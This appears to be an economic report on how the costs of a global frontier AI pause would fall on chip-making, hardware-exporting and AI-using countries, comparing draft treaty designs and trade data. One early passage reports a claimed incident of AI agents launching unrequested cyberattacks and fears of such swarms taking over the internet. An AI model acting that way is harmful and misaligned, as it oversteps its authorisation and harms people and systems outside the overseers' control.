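# How the costs of a global frontier AI pause would fall on different countries

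## What a global pause would mean and who earns from frontier AI

A global pause on frontier AI would be an international agreement to temporarily stop or cap the development of more capable AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the work of building their successors. No such agreement exists, and the draft treaties in circulation differ on what would have to stop. The costs would fall very unevenly, depending a great deal on each country's place in the supply chain. Taiwan and South Korea make the chips, American companies design them and own most of the largest data centres, and most other countries only buy the finished service.

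### Training, inference and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into text, code or an action. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text, code and images through it, often for months, while computers adjust the weights until the model predicts the material well. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) using more than 16,000 Nvidia chips. *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026) estimates that the computing for the final training run cost $50–90 million, excluding failed experiments and salaries. Its estimates for the later models GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are above $350 million. Quach and Huang are economists at AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea.

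Inference means running a trained model for its users, for example to answer a question put to a chatbot. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them.

A ban on training new models would not by itself stop inference. Firms that already use AI would keep the existing models, on whatever terms the provider sets. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take back copies that users have stored. Users can adapt such a copy to their own data, but as Quach and Huang point out, this does not raise its general ability above that of the released model. A pause would therefore leave most users with roughly the AI available when it began. Chip makers' income during a pause would depend heavily on how many chips the world kept buying for inference alone, which is much harder to predict.

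### The calls to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made the most prominent recent argument for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason is that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which he believes has sped up progress since the summer and could take it beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the result. His second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that a swarm like that could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and he argues that an extra year or two would give researchers time to make the models safer. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*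 (2026), a statement on why the world may need an "option to buy time". They also pointed out that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is why any delay would have to be international.

Neither the signatories nor Amodei asked for a pause now. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments, and he wrote that none of this means halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him on pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and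 undesirable.

In June, Anthropic itself urged the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A pause is a stronger measure than the one Amodei wants, so an estimate of its cost would probably overstate the cost of his plan.

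### Where a dollar of data-centre spending goes

The brokerage Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that one gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs about $35 billion to build, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, puts the cost at $50–60 billion. On Bernstein's figures, each dollar of the $35 billion divides roughly as follows, with about a tenth left unallocated.

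| Part of the dollar | Cents | Countries that earn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross profit on AI chips | 29 | United States |
| Cost of making those chips | 10 | South Korea and Taiwan, and behind them the Netherlands and Japan |
| Networking equipment | 13 | United States, Mexico |
| Generators, transformers, cooling and other plant | about 33 | United States, Mexico, Germany |
| General-purpose processors and storage | about 4 | United States, Taiwan, South Korea |

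The physical supply chain for frontier AI starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines project the circuit patterns of advanced chips onto silicon wafers, but they are of little use without Japanese equipment and chemicals. According to Quach and Huang, Japanese firms have 88% of the world market for the devices that coat and develop the wafers, and half the market for the light-sensitive coating. The credit insurer Atradius ranks the Netherlands as the world's eleventh-largest exporter of AI-enabling goods. The country ranks this high despite its small economy mainly because of ASML's machines.

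Taiwan turns the wafers into processors. TSMC takes about 73% of the revenue of the world's foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and does at least 80% of advanced chip-making. It also packages the processors with their memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In the first quarter of 2026, SK Hynix supplied 58% of it and Samsung 21%. The third supplier, Micron, is American.

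Memory makes up more of the cost of AI chips than fabrication does. At the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of the component cost of chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, packaging for 15% and the processor itself for 13%, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. If the ten cents it costs to make Nvidia's chips divide the same way, about six go to memory makers and about three to TSMC. Bernstein puts foundries and memory at 3–4 cents each. The two estimates cover different mixes of chips, and memory's share had been rising, from 52% at the start of 2024, so Bernstein's split may understate what Korea earns from memory.

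American chip designers earn far more from AI chip sales than Taiwan or Korea does. Nvidia holds about 80% of the market for high-end chips, and its gross profit alone is several times what all the foundries receive. The United States therefore has the most to lose, in dollars, if purchases stop. Taiwan and Korea earn less, but their economies are much smaller, so each dollar lost can matter more to them.

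Assembly of the chips into servers is harder to assign to a country. Business Sweden's *Taiwan's Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm* credits Taiwan, through firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn, with over 90% of the world's AI servers. Mexico provides an estimated 40% of American server imports, worth $46.9 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026). Both figures can be right if Taiwanese companies run plants abroad, because the first is based on the company's nationality and the second on where the servers ship from. Most of a server's price is the chips inside it, so Mexico probably keeps a small part of the $46.9 billion. Mexico also sells electrical, cooling and networking gear, which is why Axios' *The AI boom's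 hidden cost* (2026) names it as the largest source of American AI-related imports, at roughly 25%.

China also earns from the American build-out, despite the rivalry. Oxford Economics traced American data-centre spending through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and found that the largest effects outside the US were in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Vietnam and Mexico.

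Most of the finished data centres are in the United States. According to Quach and Huang, it has more than three quarters of the computing power in known clusters of AI chips, and 98% of the power at the largest frontier sites. The second figure covers only the sites that Epoch AI tracks, and Epoch estimates in *AI data centers* that its tracking covers 44% of global AI compute. Southeast Asia is a growing host. Foreign companies announced about $123 billion of data-centre projects in Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea between 2022 and 2025. The host country gets construction work, land and power revenue and some skilled jobs, while the foreign owner usually keeps the higher margins on chips, models and cloud services.

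American laboratories also earn most of the income from language models, at least outside China. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta took 96% of what businesses spent on access to these models in 2025, a figure that excludes the Chinese market, where domestic providers are strong. Users are spread around the world, and about 18% of working-age adults had used generative AI by March 2026. Most countries take part only in this last stage, paying for the service and hoping to recoup the cost through higher productivity.

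Most of the spending comes from a few American companies. Epoch AI projected in June that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside money. Private investors, mainly venture capital firms, put another $240 billion into American AI in 2025, compared with $17 billion in the European Union and $10 billion in China, where the state has long played a larger part. Gulf state funds and the Japanese group SoftBank have also invested in American laboratories, so investors in countries that make none of the hardware bear part of the risk.

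### Income, expected growth and position

A country can lose income it already earns. US Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that AI investment had lifted the exports of key supplier economies since early 2025. The boost was continuing in late November 2026, according to *The AI Boom Looks Alive and Well in Asia*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The rise came from higher chip prices as well as larger shipments, and prices can fall much faster than factories close.

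A pause would affect hardware sellers before data centre owners. Epoch AI's model puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt American data centre at about $8.5 billion, of which electricity is only about $0.6 billion (calculated from the model's inputs). Most of the rest is the cost of equipment and buildings, spread over their lifetimes. A company that has already bought chips has strong reason to keep running them, but little reason to order more if a pause rules out the next AI model.

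A pause would also reduce expected growth, including in countries that export no hardware. Quach and Huang cite an OECD projection that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade in the most exposed G7 economies, with gains up to 50% smaller in a country like Japan. A pause would remove only the part of this growth that depends on better models, since existing models would remain and many firms have barely begun to use them. The projection includes no separate figure for that part.

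Governments talk most about losing their position relative to rivals. President Trump, playing down the calls for a slowdown, said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as a plan to contain China, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. Unlike losses of income, losses of position cancel out across countries, because whatever one rival loses the other gains. A state might accept a large loss of income to keep its position, or refuse an agreement that would cost it little income because it would lock in a rival's lead.

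A country can lose in one of these three ways and gain in another, and it is easy to count the same loss twice. For example, a share price already reflects the profits that investors expect, so an analyst who adds a fall in share values to the same companies' lost future profits is double-counting.

Nobody appears to have published a country-by-country estimate of what a pause would cost, so national figures have to be inferred from trade statistics, share-price reactions, economic models, and forecasts of an AI slump in which disappointed investors cut their spending. A slump is an imperfect comparison because investors would have lost confidence in AI. Under a pause, they might be as confident as ever but unable to fund the next model, and demand for existing models could remain intact.

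Any estimate has to start with the terms of the pause, because a ban on large training runs and a ban on new data centres would cost Taiwan very different sums. Once the terms are fixed, an analyst can measure exposure, meaning how much of a country's income, wealth, growth or security depends on continued frontier development, and estimate the loss for each group of countries. Willingness to join has to be judged separately, because fear of AI or of a rival can matter more than money, whether it pushes a country to join or to stay out. The last step is to estimate compensation, which depends on which countries would otherwise stay out and how much their absence would damage the agreement.

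## Specify the pause before costing it

Three published documents show what the terms might be. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a short treaty banning AI systems above a certain size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a much broader one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a limit like theirs and asks how it should end.

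All three measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Both treaty drafts set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform that many. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit, so some companies outside the top few have already exceeded it.

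### Four designs

The simplest design is a cap on the largest training runs. Laboratories could still run experiments, train smaller models and serve customers, so they would still order chips for everything except the largest runs. Final training runs account for less than half of R&D compute spending, because companies also use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Owners could finish the data centres they are building and use them for research or inference. Most research jobs would probably survive, because better algorithms would become the main way to improve a model.

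The wording of the cap determines whether existing models can stay in use. Under Miotti's draft, states would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, so the draft would almost certainly shut down the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. That would impose costs on every country that uses them, including those with no AI industry.

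A second design halts all frontier training and the research behind it. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and research into better ways of training general-purpose models. Users would keep existing models, and research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. Chip orders would then depend on inference. Few jobs would be lost directly, since Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000.

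Owners could still complete data centres under this design, but only for permitted uses and under inspection. Within 120 days, states would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a declared facility. Inspectors could limit the bandwidth between chips, because training needs far more of it than inference. Makers of networking equipment might then lose proportionally more than chip makers. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off, so even chips used only for inference would be at some risk of shutdown.

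The boundary of research is also hard to define. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts internal inference, such as a laboratory's own coding and research agents, as part of AI research and development. A chip running an agent that helps design the next model is doing inference, but a research ban would have to cover it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) similarly argues that enforcement needs a workable distinction between inference, safety research and research that makes models more capable.

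The third design adds limits on chip production and holdings, which the full MIRI draft allows. Its governing council, at first only the United States and China, could cap yearly output of AI chips at enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A company with a half-built data centre might be unable to fill it with chips. The research ban would also cover more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them, so job losses would extend to chip companies. Those companies employ about a million people, but only a small share of them do this research.

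The clause on chipmaking machines matters especially to the Netherlands and Japan. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but they would need both the United States and China to agree before selling the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML could lose more from that clause than from the ban on training.

The fourth design is a negotiated slower pace, which is closest to what Amodei wants. No draft treaty sets out its terms, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes one possible form, in which companies agree on shares of compute that change when models reach an observable milestone. Training and construction would continue more slowly, and existing models would stay in use. Laboratories could move researchers to safety work instead of laying them off. Chip orders would keep growing if the agreed pace allowed research compute to grow.

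### Why a cap may not stop progress

Finke argues that a compute cap will not pause AI development, even if it is lower than what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap could match one that uses about 240 times as much compute today. Companies have already made progress without a larger run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

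A cap far below the frontier could still prevent new models from surpassing the best available ones for several years. If the best current model took 100 times the permitted compute (an assumed figure), runs under the cap would need about four years to match it on the same trend. It might take longer, because the trend comes from a period when laboratories could test ideas on ever larger runs.

The two treaty drafts deal with this problem differently, and their costs differ as a result. The MIRI draft bans the research, which immediately removes much of the demand for chips. Miotti's draft does not restrict the research but provides for a yearly review, on the expectation that the cap will have to be lowered, so its cost would grow over time.

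### How expected length changes investment

Laboratories buy compute long before they use it. Anthropic attributes some of its recent revenue growth to capacity it bought 12–18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Chips ordered on the day a one-year pause began would arrive as it ended or later, so a laboratory might keep ordering. In a five-year pause, the same chips would spend most of their working lives under the restrictions, and only inference could pay for them. Orders could therefore fall as soon as companies expected a long pause, even before it began. A treaty that everyone expected to collapse might cost chip makers little.

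Finke recommends five years, with a possible two-year extension, and warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could prepare before it expires. With a lead time of 12–18 months, they would start ordering again after about three and a half to four years. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its authors think the halt might have to last decades. A state that left would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, so investors could not count on an early restart. The length of the pause probably matters even more to chip makers than to laboratories, because a factory takes more years to pay for itself than a chip does.

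### An example with 100 units of chips

The best recent figures on how a frontier laboratory uses its compute come from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers, at most 7% on free users, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. It gives no separate figure for final training runs, so the example assumes that they take 20 out of every 100 units of chips, leaving 46 for other research and internal use and 34 for inference. Inference may take a larger share at other times and companies, since Epoch AI uses 40% for OpenAI.

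Suppose the frontier laboratories own 100 units and, without a pause, each use of them would double within a year, so they order another 100. Doubling is probably a cautious assumption, since Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. The example ignores worn-out chips because most chips in a fleet growing this fast are new.

It seems that laboratories could switch their research chips to serving customers during a pause. Anthropic treats its compute as a single resource shared across all workloads, and its customers want more than it can supply. If laboratories can switch, it would be wrong to subtract only the orders meant for banned uses. For the last two columns below, I assume that laboratories use the chips they already own before buying more.

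| Fall in orders, out of 100 | Freed chips stay idle, inference doubles | Freed chips reused, inference doubles | Freed chips reused, inference stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest runs | 20 | 40 | 74 |
| Same cap, with a ban on existing models above it | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| Halt to frontier training and research | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Same halt, with chip output limited to 20 units (assumed) | 80 | 100 | 100 |
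| Slower pace, with training and research growing half as fast (assumed) | 33 | 33 | 67 |

The second row assumes that all current inference uses models above the cap and that users do not switch to smaller ones. In the last column, orders would fall by 34 units even without a pause because of the stall in inference.

Under a halt, inference would double from 34 units to 68 by the end of the first year. The laboratories already own 100, so they would buy nothing, even if inference started at 40 units and doubled. Inference would have to almost triple from 34 units before they needed new chips. In the second year, another doubling would take inference to 136 units, and the laboratories would order 36, compared with 200 without a pause. The limit on chip output would then matter for the first time, because it would hold those orders to 20. If inference stayed at 34 units instead, 66 would stand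 idle, and the laboratories would not need replacements for about three years, assuming a fifth of the original chips wore out each year.

Inference might well triple. Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, even though a shortage of compute held it back, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply. A pause would also end efficiency gains like those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which the company says cut the cost of a task by about 40%, so each task would keep needing as many chips. But some of the growth in demand comes from better models, and a pause would remove that part.

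Existing contracts would delay the fall. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of further capacity, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and might have to pay for chips it no longer wanted. The cancellation terms would determine whether Anthropic, its cloud providers or the chip makers bore the loss.

The table covers only frontier laboratories, and other buyers account for much of the market. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Assuming they place 45% of all orders and everyone else buys as before, a halt would reduce world orders by 30% if the freed chips stayed idle and by 45% if the laboratories reused them. The fall could be larger, because the leading laboratories have been growing faster than the rest of the market and so probably place a larger share of new orders. They could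 also rent out spare chips, as SpaceX already does to Anthropic and Google, and the companies renting them would then buy fewer.

### What an analyst should record

The three documents settle the five main choices as follows.

| Choice | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21 | Training above 10^24 FLOP, related research, chip holdings and production | Training above a compute limit |
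| Length | No fixed end, yearly review | No fixed end, review every three years | Five years, perhaps two more |
| Exit rule | An agency may lift the cap on compelling evidence of safety; states may leave on six months' notice | The halt lasts until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous; states may leave on 12 months' notice | A new organisation proposes conditions for easing the limit; states may leave on four months' notice |
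| Membership | Open to all, in force 60 days after two states ratify | United States and China first, then as many others as possible | NATO members and China |
| Existing models | Banned above the cap | Still in use, with little further training | Probably still in use |

The costs of a pause depend on which countries join, a detail that is easy to overlook. Any two states could bring Miotti's treaty into force, and if the large AI powers stayed out, chip orders would hardly change. Members of the MIRI agreement would refuse to sell chips to outsiders, making it harder to move data-centre construction to non-member countries. Taiwan needs a separate entry because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

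## Choose measures of national exposure

A fall in orders is only part of what a pause would cost a country, and a pause would also bring some countries benefits. The full sum for one country is:

A country's net cost from a pause is the sum of its losses minus the benefits it receives. The losses are production income, investment and wealth, forgone productivity growth, and security or position. The benefits are the value the country places on lower risk and the losses it avoids in industries AI would displace.

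Each term is the difference between a world with the pause and one without it, over the same number of years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assumes in its October 2026 forecast that the AI boom will fade over time, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India* (2026). An analyst who instead projects the recent boom forward would overestimate growth without a pause, and so blame the pause for some losses that the IMF expects anyway.

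### The six terms

Production income is what workers, companies and the government earn at home from making AI goods and services. The loss is smaller if they can earn money in other ways during the pause. For instance, a memory factory could sell more to phone makers, though probably at a lower price. Production income is the easiest term to measure, because trade statistics and company accounts cover most of it.

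Lost investment and wealth covers data centres that owners no longer build and falls in the value of residents' assets, including shares in foreign companies. A cancelled data centre costs the country less than its full price because the investor keeps the money. The country loses the builders' income and any return the project would have earned above the investor's next-best option. Construction and share-ownership statistics give a reasonable estimate of the builders' lost income but not of the lost extra return.

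Forgone productivity growth is the growth that businesses miss because better AI models arrive later. Estimates come from economic models, which vary widely. World Trade Organization (WTO) economists estimate that AI could raise world GDP by 12–13% by 2040, a projection that the WTO's *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (2025) calls optimistic. That is about 0.8 percentage points a year, the top of the 0.1–0.8 range that The Truth International attributes to the IMF. Neither estimate separates the growth that existing AI models can deliver from the growth that would need new ones. If half the growth needed new models, a five-year pause would leave world GDP between 0.25% and 2% lower at the end. Some of that loss might be temporary, if growth caught up afterwards.

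A country's security and its position relative to other countries have no market price. An analyst might estimate what a government would have to spend on defence to restore its position, but some positions can't be restored by spending. The estimated loss can also be negative, since a country that is behind may benefit from having time to catch up.

The value of lower risk depends on how likely a government thinks an AI disaster is and how much it thinks a pause would help. If it believes a pause would reduce by one percentage point the chance of a disaster costing a year's GDP, that reduction is worth 1% of a year's GDP to it. A government that fears human extinction would put the value many times higher, enough to outweigh everything else in the sum. It is probably better to estimate the other terms first, then work out how large this one must be for the country to break even.

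The last term is the income that call centres, software contractors and similar businesses would keep because the pause delayed better AI. Export and employment data show how much these industries earn, but not how much of that income they would lose to better AI. Some productivity models already subtract the income of displaced workers, and analysts using those models should leave this term out.

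### What each measure leaves out

No single statistic covers the whole sum, and most of the available ones bear on only one or two terms.

| Measure | Term it helps to estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI goods as a share of exports | Production income | The cost of imported parts, sales at home, and services |
| Domestic value added | Production income | Who owns the profits, and what workers could earn elsewhere |
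| Contribution to GDP growth | Production income and investment | Income from AI that has stopped growing, and most gains from using AI |
| AI investment as a share of GDP | Investment | The imported part of the spending, and its later returns |
| AI companies' share of the stock market | Wealth | Foreign ownership, unlisted companies, and residents' shares abroad |
| Tax revenue from AI companies | The government's part of production income | Take-home pay, after-tax profits, and profits that companies book in other countries |
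| Index of AI preparedness | Productivity growth | Any amount of money, and the split between existing and future models |

For a hardware exporter, domestic value added is the best starting point because it excludes imported inputs. However, analysts calculate it from input-output tables, which usually appear several years late, while export figures appear monthly. A reasonable compromise is to multiply the latest exports by the latest available value-added share, although that share may now be higher if chip prices have risen faster than costs. Suppliers in other countries also earn part of each export's value, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) charts these spillovers for the technology exports of Korea and Taiwan.

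Contributions to growth are harder to interpret. AI investment accounted for as much as half of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *America's Tariffs Jolted the Global Economy* (2025). The IMF's annual report estimated the contribution at 0.5 percentage points for the whole year, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026). That would be less than a quarter of growth if the economy grew by about 2.3%, the IMF's forecast for 2026. The two estimates cover different periods and may cover different spending, since the larger one includes research and development.

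Imports may also explain some of the gap. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the servers it buys from abroad. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, found in *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown* that servers and similar computers made up about three quarters of the growth in American goods imports in 2025. The IMF expects the large volume of imports used in AI investment to offset the boost that investment gives the American economy, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). For the same reason, a pause would reduce American GDP by much less than it reduced American spending on data centres.

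GDP can also understate the loss from a cancelled training run. Companies often record the cost of training a large model as a running expense rather than an investment, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber in New York. Suppose a laboratory rents $100 million of computing from an American provider and statisticians treat the rent as a running expense. The rent then raises the provider's contribution to GDP and lowers the laboratory's by the same amount. Cancelling the run might therefore barely change measured GDP that year, even if the model would have been valuable.

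Indices of AI preparedness score countries on conditions such as internet access, skills and regulation. A country with a high score could probably make good use of new models, so it would forgo more growth in a pause. But it could probably also get more out of the models it already has. The indices therefore rank countries by how much they could gain from AI in general, and a ranking by how much they would lose in a pause may be different.

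### Four errors in an invented economy

A hypothetical economy with a GDP of $500 billion exports $100 billion of AI servers each year. The servers contain $70 billion of imported chips and parts, so the economy keeps $30 billion, of which $20 billion is wages and taxes and $10 billion is profits. A five-year pause reduces the number of servers it sells by 40%, at unchanged prices. The simplifying assumptions are that sales would otherwise have stayed flat and that idle workers and factories stay idle.

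The first error is to count gross exports as income. The country's exports fall by $40 billion a year, or $200 billion over the pause, but it also stops buying $28 billion of imported parts each year. Its income therefore falls by $12 billion a year, or $60 billion over the pause.

A second error is to add the fall in share prices to the $60 billion, which already includes the lost profits behind that fall. The server companies' profits fall by $4 billion a year, so if investors ignore interest and expect the pause to last five years, the shares lose $20 billion. If foreigners own half the shares, $10 billion of that loss also belongs to other countries. Residents' losses on shares in foreign AI companies do belong in the sum, because the country's own production figures leave them out.

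Foreign companies have also announced $50 billion of data centres in the country, and the third error is to assume that the pause would cancel all of it. They have already spent $10 billion and would have dropped another $20 billion of projects even without a pause. Of the remaining $20 billion, $15 billion would have paid for imported equipment, leaving $5 billion for local builders and suppliers. Real announcements, including those for data centres in Asia, need the same care. So do the outside forecasts, repeated in the IMF's annual report, that private AI investment could top $2 trillion in 2026.

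| Five-year loss, $ billion | With the errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Server exports | 200 | 60 |
| Fall in share prices | 20 | 0 |
| Profits belonging to foreign owners | 0 | −10 |
| Data centres | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 270 | 55 |
| Share of five years' GDP | 10.8% | 2.2% |

The three errors together make the loss look about five times as large as it is.

The fourth error, confusing a fall in price with a fall in output, can make a loss look too small. If the country sold 10% fewer servers at the old price, it would lose $3 billion a year, because it would also buy fewer parts. If it sold the same number at a 10% lower price and the parts cost as much as before, it would lose $10 billion, a third of what it earns from servers after paying for parts. Real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes, would not fall, because the factories would still make as many servers. Profits would fall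 first and jobs later, if at all. Foreign buyers would gain the same $10 billion, so the world as a whole would not lose.

### Trade in AI goods

AI goods accounted for about half the growth in world trade between 2023 and 2025, based on figures from Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist, quoted in Cyprus Mail. She said that world trade grew 8.3% and trade in AI goods grew 29%, and that world trade would have grown only 4.6% without AI goods. The 4.6% could be the growth rate of all other trade, in which case AI goods started with about 15% of world trade and accounted for 53% of its growth. It could also be what remains of the 8.3% after subtracting the contribution of AI goods, in which case they started with about 13% and accounted for 45%.

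The WTO's figures are higher than the IMF's. The value of trade in AI goods grew 16% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to La Nación's *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026). The first two figures compound to 52% over two years, against the IMF's 29%. The IMF probably uses a longer list of goods, adjusts for price increases, or both.

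The WTO seems to have changed its list of AI goods during 2026. In March, its chief economist, Staiger (2026), put these goods at nearly 17% of world goods trade at the end of 2025, up from about 13% in 2023, in *AI investment and Middle East conflict shape outlook for global trade*. In October, the WTO put them at 14.8% in the first half of 2026, roughly double the share in 2016–2023, according to The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (2026). The share is unlikely to have fallen while trade in AI goods was growing faster than other goods trade, so a shorter list is the most likely explanation. Analysts should take the start and end figures for a comparison from the same edition.

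In 2025 the WTO counted semiconductors, servers, telecommunications equipment and about 100 other product lines as AI-related goods, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth* (2025). Many of these go into phones, cars and ordinary office networks, and even a short list would include goods that sell without frontier AI. Trade figures that exclude AI-related goods are therefore a poor guide to trade during a pause, when phone makers would still buy chips and AI companies would still buy some for inference.

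Price changes also make the recent numbers harder to interpret. The WTO says AI goods supplied 47% of the growth in goods trade in the first half of 2026. With the 67% growth rate and the 14.8% share, this implies that the value of all goods trade rose by about 14%. Its volume rose by only 3.5%, so most of the increase must have come from prices, including the price of oil, and from exchange rates. An analyst would need to separate these effects from volume growth for AI goods alone before using the 67% to estimate how much factory output is at stake.

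### Who buys, and where the growth is

The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imports of AI goods, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Net demand means imports minus exports. It is a better guide to final buyers than gross imports because it leaves out most of the chips that a country such as Malaysia or Mexico imports, assembles and sells on. If the two countries agreed to a pause, exporters could lose much of their market whether or not their own governments signed.

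However, the figure does not measure frontier AI demand. It leaves out chips the two countries make for themselves, and China's share may include many chips for phones and cars.

The IMF also calculates that 32 countries account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in its April report. Part of the change is due to AI. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, which the IMF ranks as the top exporters of AI hardware, had beaten its forecasts by July, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

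War in the Middle East probably accounts for another part. The Straits Times lists forecast contractions for 2026 of 16.7% in Kuwait, 15.6% in Qatar and 3.3% in Saudi Arabia. When some economies shrink, fewer of the others are needed to reach 95% of the net total. If four countries each add $25 billion to world output, all four are needed to reach 95%. If one of them instead shrinks by $25 billion, the total falls to $50 billion and any two of the other three supply all of it. For the same reason, Asia can contribute 4.0 percentage points of a 3.9% rise in world goods trade, as in the WTO's 2026 forecast reported in CNA's *WTO lifts global trade outlook as AI boom powers Asian growth* (2026).

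The 32 are therefore not a list of countries that a pause would hurt. A large economy can be among them because its own consumers' spending drives its growth, even if it sells no AI goods. A small chip exporter that depends heavily on AI may be left out because it adds too little to world growth.

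## Test the measures against AI slump forecasts and market falls

No country has had a pause, so the nearest evidence on its cost comes from forecasts of an AI slump and from market falls when investors feared one. The IMF published a slump scenario in October 2026, and Asian chip shares fell in September and November after news that suggested limits on AI.

### The IMF's slump scenario

In the IMF's slump scenario, investors lose confidence and withdraw because AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn much less than hoped. American investment then drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices crash and the dollar weakens, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The IMF stressed that this is not a forecast, and it did not say whether the slump was more likely than its two other AI scenarios.

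Falling share prices spread the damage beyond AI companies. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, said households and businesses would spend less as their wealth fell, an effect that matters most in the United States. His colleague Jason Wu warned that AI companies might struggle to service their debts if the revenue they expected didn't arrive. Lenders would then probably charge more or lend less, even to companies with no connection to AI.

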